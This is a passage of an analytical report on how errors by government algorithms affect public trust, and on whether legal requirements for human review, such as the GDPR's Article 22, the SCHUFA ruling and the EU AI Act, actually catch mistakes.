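| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
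| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits in Michigan | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

The gap appeared every time, even among people who worked with technology, but it was modest. A gap of 0.35 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time. Both groups thought further errors were more likely than not.

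No group read a story without an error, so these figures can't show how much the story raised anyone's expectations. Some of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people. To limit this, Longoni and colleagues told participants in some studies that 35 to 40% of such calculations are wrong on average, and the gap remained.

Reading about an algorithm's failure also made people less willing to apply for benefits from an agency that used one. On a scale where 7 means "unlikely to apply", the parents averaged 3.97 after the algorithm story and 2.93 after the human one. In a sample matched to the US population, the averages for disability benefits were 3.15 and 2.63. Both groups still leaned towards applying, and their answers were stated intentions, not actual applications.

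The largest gap was in trust. In a study of 200 people, participants read a story about a failure to prevent child abuse in Allegheny County. The story attributed the failure to the police, who do not run the county's real screening tool. Participants then rated their trust in Rhode Island's police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. These ratings don't separate the effect of the failure from any dislike people already had of algorithms in police work.

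### Are all algorithms alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to see members of their own group as varied and outsiders as much the same. Participants regarded algorithms as outsiders, and rated algorithms doing a given task as more alike (5.60 out of 7) than people doing the same task (4.46). In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. This is weak evidence that perceived similarity caused the gap, because participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, and those who expected the next algorithm to fail might have rated algorithms as similar for that reason.

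A better test changed the belief directly by telling some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms therefore have very little in common. These participants rated the next algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those not told this, and their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating of the next person. The wording came close to telling people what to answer, but the result is still evidence against the idea that they simply dislike algorithms. The gap between ratings of the algorithm and the person did not vary with scores on a 16-question quiz about AI, but it was larger among participants who were less comfortable with new technology.

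It is sometimes reasonable to generalise from one algorithm's errors to another's. Courts in many places use the same Public Safety Assessment, so a badly chosen weight would affect all of them, whereas one clerk's carelessness in Arkansas is little evidence about clerks in Kentucky. But Robodebt's averaging rule is no reason to expect errors from Britain's advances model. To judge a second system, people would need to know whether it shares software, data or rules with the one that failed, and agencies seldom publish this.

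The stories may also have exaggerated the gap by describing "a person" calculating benefits for a whole state, which suggests one incompetent employee. A human failure on that scale would normally involve training, managers and rules, and other states might have the same problems. One study partly answers this objection. It included a scandal at an organisation, which participants generalised no more than an individual's error.

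Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human. Respondents assigned more responsibility to the agency when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency could therefore reduce the blame it receives by buying a tool instead of building one, even if the tool it buys makes just as many mistakes.

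### What happens when people hear about benefits or risks

People may also lose trust before anything has gone wrong, if they learn what could. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three descriptions of how the country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each subject, chance determined which of five versions they read:

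- Officials or judges do the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions.
- AI makes the process faster and more consistent.
- AI brings the same benefits, but officials have lost the skills to check it.
- AI brings the same benefits, but its decisions are very hard to challenge.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can find out how it decides.

After each description, participants rated how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that the country or they themselves were losing control over important decisions.

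| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but officials cannot check | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but secret | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but people also felt less in control. Adding any of the three risks lowered trust by about a full point compared with the benefits alone. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

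Trust fell less consistently for welfare than on average. Compared with the human version, the risks lowered trust by 0.55 to 0.65 points for tax but by only 0.20 to 0.40 points for welfare, where only the effect of secrecy was statistically significant. This is possibly because the human welfare office was already described as unattractive, with waits of four to six weeks and hardship for people in urgent need.

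The comparison is also uneven because no participant read about a human office that gave no reasons or was nearly impossible to challenge. The experiment therefore can't show that people mind secrecy more in a machine than in an official. It does show that support based on efficiency is easily lost. An agency that advertises only faster decisions may gain some trust, then lose more than it gained when people learn that the system gives no reasons or is hard to challenge.

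### A bad experience or a bad report

In 2023, a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, tested whether personal experience affects people's views more than what they read. The researchers first asked American workers whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. They then offered two follow-up jobs, one paying $1 and the other $3.

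Each worker received a message saying that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assessed them, and giving them the better or the worse job. In fact, chance decided both the message and the job, and both jobs involved the same work. Workers rated eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unconnected employer asked them about public policy again, and 1,502 workers answered.

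Being managed by an algorithm had no detectable effect on workers' support for AI in public policy, even among those it had supposedly turned down for the better job. Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had noticed it, but they didn't seem to draw conclusions about government from the experience.

The comments changed opinions, and the change lasted for days. Workers who read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely than the fashion group to support this. People who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading positive comments, so they were not just picking out what they already believed. Opinions hardly changed on parole and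 restraining orders, the kind of decisions for which support for AI was already lowest.

This suggests that news about an algorithm could affect the opinions of far more people than the algorithm's own decisions do. But the experiment is weak evidence about the victims of a scandal, because losing $2 on a small job is much less serious than receiving a false debt notice, and the workers had no proof that the algorithm had made a mistake. The experiment also measured support for a policy, which may change while trust in the agency stays the same.

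### Does a human make the process seem fairer?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much a human did. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of decisions about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures, without learning how any decision turned out:

| Procedure | Perceived fairness (1–7) | Perceived accuracy (1–7) |
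|---|---|---|
| Human analyses every case alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm assists, and human also analyses every case | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm assists, and human analyses only some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides, and human cannot override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought it fairest to have both a human and an algorithm look at every case, and least fair to let the algorithm decide alone. The two ratings differed by 0.56 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Much of the preference for both seems to come from a belief that two assessments are more accurate than one. Perceived accuracy did not explain the low rating for letting the algorithm decide alone, so people had some other objection to it.

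*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports similar preferences in an experiment on child protection with 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland. Leaving discretion to a human and being open about the algorithm both made decisions seem more legitimate, with larger effects among administrators. An earlier outline of the research, *AI in the Public Eye*, had predicted that citizens would care more than civil servants about disclosure. If the people who design such systems value these safeguards more than the public does, they may overestimate how much the safeguards will increase public trust.

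Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, found that 2,100 people in Hungary trusted decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring and transport more when a human was involved, but not decisions about financial investments. The study didn't cover courts or welfare offices, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

The clearest exception comes from Britain. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people to choose repeatedly between two systems for issuing visas or parking permits. The systems differed at random in features including cost, accuracy, the right to appeal and the share of the decision left to a human, which ranged from none to 75%. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people have to weigh it against others.

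People found visa systems more acceptable when humans were more involved, and the same was true of parking permit systems in which officials had little discretion. But when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred only 25% human involvement. These effects were small compared with those of accuracy and cost, and human involvement raised perceived fairness only for visas. It also did little to compensate for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy.

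### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what participants were told. Horvath and colleagues gave an accuracy rate for each algorithm, from 80% to 99%. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gave none, so their participants may have treated a human check as a sign of accuracy. If so, an agency that published its error rates would gain less trust from mentioning its human reviewers, because people would already know how accurate its decisions were.

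The type of decision also matters. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks but algorithms fairer for simple ones. In another study they cite, by Miller and Keiser, black participants preferred automated traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested black residents were under-represented in the local police. People may want a human when they expect mercy or understanding, but prefer a machine if they expect officials to be prejudiced or show favouritism. Concern about favouritism could explain the result for parking permits, since an official with wide discretion can do favours.

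Averages can also hide two opposing groups. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* reports that people generally preferred humans, even when the human and the algorithm had the same error rates. This preference came from a subset of people who expected humans to do better in reality, while another group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to do better. Both groups wanted much the same performance from a decision-maker, so evidence about which one makes fewer errors might persuade some people in each. Adding a human to every process would please only the group that prefers humans.

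### Explanations, notice and a hearing

For *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) ran another conjoint experiment, in which 1,213 American adults judged proposals for using algorithms in government programmes. The proposals varied randomly in nine features. People found a proposal more acceptable if it offered an explanation of the decision, notice to the person affected, a chance to be heard or human involvement. Accuracy mattered most to their judgements of efficiency, and the policy area mattered most to their judgements of fairness and acceptability.

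Representative German surveys with more than 3,000 participants appear to point the other way. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports that people would give up transparency, and a say for interested groups in the design, for small gains in effectiveness. These findings may be compatible. The German surveys concerned policing and health care and asked about influence over an algorithm's design, whereas a hearing gives people influence over their own case, which they could easily care about more.

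Notice, explanation and a hearing can correct mistakes as well as gain approval. The person affected, like the man in the bail example, may know relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, while a reviewer who sees only the same file as the algorithm has much less to add.

An explanation can raise trust without helping anyone find an error. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes an experiment in which 717 people tested a mock version of a system used by the Dutch police. Explaining the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. This is welcome only if the recommendation is good, and the experiment did not test whether people could recognise a bad one.

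### Reassurance without correction

Mentioning a human may work in the same way. In one study, Longoni and colleagues told participants that an algorithm in Michigan had got most disability benefits wrong. Some then read that an algorithm would make the final decision in Ohio, and others that a person would make it with an algorithm's help. On average, participants rated Ohio's likelihood of making errors at 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone and 4.30 when a person was in charge. After a story about human error, the average rating for a person deciding alone was 4.60, which was not significantly different from 4.30.

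The participants apparently assumed that a person with the final say would catch errors, though nothing in the text gave them a reason to think so. They were not told how often Ohio's official would check a calculation, or whether the official could recognise a wrong one.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's ratings also suggest that even limited human involvement can make a procedure seem much fairer. Adding a human who usually relied on the algorithm closed 0.20 points of the 0.25-point gap in perceived fairness between the algorithm alone and a human alone. That human could still override the algorithm and sometimes analysed a case. People rated the procedure higher when the human analysed every case, so they do value the human's work when they know about it, though in ordinary life they rarely know.

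People seem to lose trust when they learn that nobody really reviews a machine's decisions. Wuttke and colleagues described tax and welfare decisions that were hard to challenge. A human had to approve each decision, but overworked staff approved most of them without real review. Participants trusted this process less than they trusted human officials, and the difference was clear for tax. The descriptions also mentioned staff cuts and slow appeals, so the lack of real review may have caused only part of the difference.

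If an algorithm wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 claims and an official signs each letter without opening the file, there are still 100 wrong refusals. If the signature makes claimants think that someone has checked their case, fewer may appeal, which would leave more of the errors uncorrected. None of these experiments measured appeals, but this possibility is a good reason not to treat higher trust as evidence that human oversight works.

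A simple experiment could test whether human review reassures people because it corrects errors or just because it exists. One group would read that a reviewer caught 5 of the last 100 errors, a second that the reviewer caught 60, and a third only that a reviewer exists. If the third group trusted the process about as much as the second, people would be assuming a thorough check that the agency had not promised.

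### From invented cases to real scandals

Nearly all these studies measured people's opinions minutes after they read a text. Anger may fade within days, or grow as newspapers report new victims. Many participants were paid online workers, who are not typical claimants. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample, for example, 63% were men and more than three quarters had a degree.

The texts also specify who or what made the mistake, which is unclear in real scandals. The Dutch affair involved a risk model, officials and harsh laws, so someone who blames politicians for it may not become more suspicious of algorithms. The experiment in which Ohio put a person in charge is an especially poor guide to the Dutch case, because nobody in the story had been overseeing the algorithm that failed. Dutch officials were involved throughout, so the promise of a human reviewer might not reassure parents at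 all.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, come closest to connecting an experiment with a real scandal, though they studied how officials use advice rather than how much citizens trust officials. They had earlier found selective adherence among citizens, who followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype. They found no such pattern among 1,345 Dutch civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may always have differed from other citizens, and nobody had given them the same test before the scandal.

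Better evidence would come from regularly asking the same people how much they trust particular agencies, starting before a scandal. Researchers could then measure whether distrust spreads from one algorithm to others:

spread = change in trust in other agencies known to use algorithms − change in trust in similar agencies that do not

If trust fell equally in agencies with and without algorithms, people would be reacting to government in general. A larger fall for the agencies with algorithms would support the experiments' findings, provided people knew which agencies used them and nothing else had affected only those agencies. Researchers should also ask survey respondents whom or what they blame, and could compare the answers with the number of people who apply for benefits.

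In a further test, an agency could randomly assign claimants to receive letters with either accurate figures on how often reviewers change a decision or only a statement that a person has reviewed their case. It would count the appeals and have independent staff recheck a random sample of cases from each group. If the group without figures trusted the agency more and appealed less, even though their decisions contained just as many errors, mentioning a reviewer would be protecting the agency and harming claimants.

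## Laws that require a human in the decision

People tend to find a process fairer when a human takes part, and several legislatures have made human involvement a legal requirement. The European Union has done so in two laws. Its data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so an agency may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a person. Its newer AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, no matter how many people already take part. Under either law, it can be hard to tell whether the person checks the decision or just signs it.

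### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A welfare agency would normally rely on the last exception.

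An agency can try to get around the word "solely" by letting a computer produce a score, having an official sign the letter, and saying that the official decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

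If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract with the person.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low.

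Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. Where a law authorises it, people must at least be able to give their own view, challenge the result and get a human to intervene. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scores, so it did not declare them unlawful. Even so, it went further than the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had responded to a secret formula mainly with written warnings to judges.

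### A judge who agrees 70% of the time and a clerk who always does

The GDPR does not cover the prosecution of crimes, for which a separate EU directive has a similar rule on automated decisions. The CJEU's reasoning can still be tried out on a judge who follows a risk score 70% of the time. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants and release for the other 700:

| | Follows "detain" | Follows "release" | Overall agreement |
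|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 300 of 300 | 400 of 700 | 70% |
| Judge B | 0 of 300 | 700 of 700 | 70% |

Judge A detains everyone with a bad score, much as banks refused loans to people with low SCHUFA scores, while Judge B never detains anyone because of a bad score. The CJEU relied on what happened to people with low scores, so the overall figure of 70% is the wrong one to use.

Even the right figure shows only how often a judge agrees with the score, not how much the judge relies on it. The commissioner in Dane County agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases even when he had not seen it. Judge A, who detains 600 of the 1,000 defendants, might have detained the same 300 without any score. Measuring reliance requires comparing similar cases in which the judge saw the score, did not see it, or saw a different one.

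If a clerk refuses every claim that the score marks as high-risk and never opens a file, the score alone determines the outcome. If she reads every file and still agrees with the score every time, she can say that she reached her own view. That is believable for ten claims but not for several thousand, because even a good score is sometimes wrong. A record with no overrides is therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that she relied on the score.

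Most real cases fall between these two. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the court gave no percentage. The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as noted on Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law. Another court could reach the opposite result about the same score if a lender used it more cautiously.

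It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to an agency that calculates its own scores. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank lacked the information needed to explain the score. A welfare office with its own model has that information, so that part of the reasoning does not apply. However, its officials could still sign decisions based on the score without assessing the case themselves.

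These laws are also hard to apply to scores that only select people for a check. The British caseworkers who review requests for benefit advances cannot see the score, so they do not use it when they refuse a request, but the score alone determines who has to wait for a review. Whether a wait affects someone "similarly significantly" presumably depends on its length. A day seems too short, but a parent in the Netherlands who went without childcare benefit until an official dealt with the claim would have a much stronger argument.

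### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including systems that evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, estimate the risk of reoffending, or assist judges. Four of these duties bear directly on joint decisions:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
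| Article 26 | The agency using it | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, before first use | Assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell the regulator the results |
| Article 49 | The developer and public bodies | Register the system and its use in an EU database, with law enforcement entries kept from the public |

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and set the output aside or halt the system (Bauer, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). The Dutch officials who received high-scoring childcare claims without reasons could hardly have interpreted the scores correctly. Blind review would also be awkward under this rule, because a caseworker cannot interpret a score she never sees. To keep blind review, an agency would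 probably have to assign oversight to someone else.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator enforcing these duties can see whether an agency appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would notice a mistake. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The rights assessment in Article 27 must describe the planned human oversight, but need not include evidence that the oversight works.

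The AI Act might not cover some of the systems in earlier cases. According to its preamble, it should not apply to systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so a European version would have fallen outside the Act but still under Article 22 of the GDPR. It is less clear whether a points table like the PSA's would count as AI.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that deadline. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bauer gives the new dates:

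- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits and justice.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already had comply. Some risk scores now in use may therefore not have to meet these duties for several more years.

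### Adding a person does not change the risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Under these guidelines, an agency therefore cannot avoid the high-risk duties by having an official approve each output, even if the official has real power to overturn it.

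The Act exempts a listed system if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already completed. The type of human involvement can matter in this one limited way, since the developer can point to what people do in the process to show that the system's task is that small.

But a system that profiles people can't use this exemption. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability. Risk scores generally do this, so their developers can almost never use the exemption if the score's intended purpose is on the list and the tool counts as AI. The European Commission also says that authorities should assess linked components together, so a developer couldn't qualify by splitting one scoring system into several parts that each look harmless.

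This reading may still change. The general part of the same draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

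### Canada grades the stakes, Britain moves the human to the end

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. In the directive's original form, departments could fully automate decisions at the two lower levels, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher ones. Requiring a human where mistakes do the most harm is sensible if human involvement reduces mistakes. The directive does not cover most Canadian welfare offices and child protection agencies, because they are provincial.

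In November 2025 the Canadian government also published a register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, to work more efficiently. The entries include each system's purpose, developer, data sources and stage of development, but generally leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain outputs. The public therefore cannot use the register to find out whether an official ever overrules a given tool. The systems may still have human oversight, since the study examined only their register entries.

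Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally let a computer make significant decisions alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, challenge it and get a human to intervene. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

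The old British rule generally called for a human to be involved before the decision unless an exception applied, while the new one generally requires that a human be available afterwards. The change may make little difference to benefit claimants, because the old rule already allowed automated decisions if a law authorised them. But human intervention on request helps only people who realise that something is wrong and ask for it. Under Robodebt, only about one debt in 2,000 reached external review.

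### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), who ran the bail experiments with Chen, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they share two flaws. The first is that they require people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the evidence suggests people do badly.

The second flaw is that if the human check does not work, a rule requiring one makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing it. The rule also helps both the vendor and the agency avoid blame. The vendor can say that its product only advises, as SCHUFA did, and the agency can say that an official decided. Britain's DWP came close to that second argument when it saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination in its advances model, mainly because a caseworker reviews every referral.

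Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

To meet the first requirement, an agency would need to know three rates. Let e be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. Then:

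error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 100 of a tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer corrects 40 of them. If she also wrongly changes 27 of the 900 correct outputs (3%), the total falls from 100 errors to 87. If she wrongly changes 45 (5%), it rises to 105. She overrides the tool more often in the second case, 85 times instead of 67, and might look more diligent. An agency that reports only how often staff override a tool has therefore not shown that oversight reduces errors.

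A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency that cannot prove oversight works keeps its old process, which nobody has had to justify. Amsterdam gave up its model and went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased. A fairer rule would require the agency to produce the same figures for its existing decisions and compare the two. Public approval is also unlikely to pick out good tools. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the model before the pilot had produced any results, partly on principle, and better error rates might not have changed its mind.

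### Do reviewers catch the worst mistakes?

A reviewer who can't improve every decision might still stop the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. For each student, they had nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose almost identical recommendations from the two sources and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

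Chance decided who could change the recommendations. For 108 participants the recommendation simply became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the model to the other person | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to intervene made participants more favourable towards the algorithm but made their answers slightly worse. They changed 63% of the recommendations overall, but they changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did adjust these bad recommendations, they also moved them by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest).

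These results support Green, though letting people intervene increased the average error by only about 3%, and the gap between 60% and 64% is also small. A more important limitation is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. The model's worst errors usually occurred when a student had done much better or worse than others with a similar profile, which nothing in the profile would have revealed. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer who has only the algorithm's information can't be relied on to find its worst mistakes. It provides little evidence about a judge who has heard from the defendant's lawyer. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that the reviewer's expertise and information could change the result.

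Evidence from experts at work is more mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Applicants whose more favourable score was shown were not meaningfully more likely to get in.

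So these officers did not pass on the models' arbitrary differences, which is part of the purpose of oversight. However, they may have done so by largely ignoring the score, and a reviewer who ignores a tool also loses whatever it gets right. The score did not set a default decision, and officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models did not use. Discretion can also do harm. Lee and colleagues note that Kentucky judges overrode the bail default with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

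Their method could also help answer the question SCHUFA left open. An agency with two equally good models could randomly choose which model's score to show its staff. If decisions changed with the score, staff would be drawing strongly on it. The test would not require scoring anyone with a model known to be worse.

### Redesigning oversight

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but want to improve oversight instead of giving it a smaller role. One option is to change when the reviewer sees the output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge simulated defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. A court could therefore ask judges to write down a provisional decision before seeing the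 score. This would also create a record of how often judges changed their decisions after seeing it, though it would add work to hearings that last a few minutes.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose three layers of oversight: someone checks individual outputs as they appear, someone else looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a stricter standard than having trained staff in place. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

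The second layer answers one of Green's points well. A caseworker who reads one file at a time, however competent, cannot see that a model flags foreign applicants twice as often as others, but an analyst with a year of results can. However, the framework came out of a research seminar, and the proposal is an untested design and template. Gaube and colleagues list how to achieve and measure effective oversight among the open problems.

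The AI Act therefore differs from Green's proposal mostly in whether an agency may use a tool before it has evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes. Green would not allow this, while under the Act the agency can start once it has appointed suitable people and described what they will do.

An agency could collect some of that evidence cheaply by mixing old cases with known errors into its staff's training. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 such errors, the agency could be fairly confident that they would catch between 50% and 70% of similar ones. It would also have to include correct outputs, to see how many the reviewers wrongly changed. People may pay more attention in a test than in their ordinary work, so the results would be an upper estimate of how well they usually perform.

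### Checks that do not depend on the reviewer

A law can also require protections that work even when the reviewer misses a mistake. One is a randomised **trial before launch**. The law would have to delay the launch until the results are in, which Dane County did not do. Trials are less useful for rare disasters such as child deaths. No county has enough of them for a trial to detect a change, so the trial would have to measure something more common, as the Colorado trial did with hospital visits.

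Published error rates would let outsiders check a tool after launch. The law would need to specify which rates, since the vendor of COMPAS and its critics each had a figure that supported their side. It should require the rates of false positives and false negatives for each group, for both the score and the final decisions. An agency can measure false negatives only if it checks a random sample of people whom the tool did not flag.

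The right to contest a decision under Article 22 does not by itself stop the agency from acting on it, but an appeal that suspends action would. If people who disputed a benefit debt did not have to pay until their appeal was decided, the agency would have to wait for the money whenever it was slow, and would have a reason to check debts before sending them. Some people would appeal just to postpone payment. That delay seems acceptable for a debt but not when a child is in immediate danger, where a hearing within days of the removal would be a better safeguard. Suspension would not help people who never appeal, so the notice also has to show how the agency calculated the debt.

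Finally, someone needs the **power to stop** the whole system. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to halt it, but a caseworker who doubts one file has neither the system-wide figures nor the seniority to stop a national programme. The lawyers who doubted Robodebt lacked this power, and Australia's reformed tribunal still has to refer systemic problems to a department. A law could give the power to a body outside the agency and define in advance what would trigger its use.

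Suppose independent staff rechecked a random 400 of each week's 20,000 debt notices and had to suspend the system if more than 40 (10%) were wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, they would expect to find about 80 wrong notices, and almost certainly more than 60, so one week's sample would be enough to stop the system. The staff would have to find out what people had really earned in each fortnight, because every notice would appear correct if they only repeated the averaging calculation.
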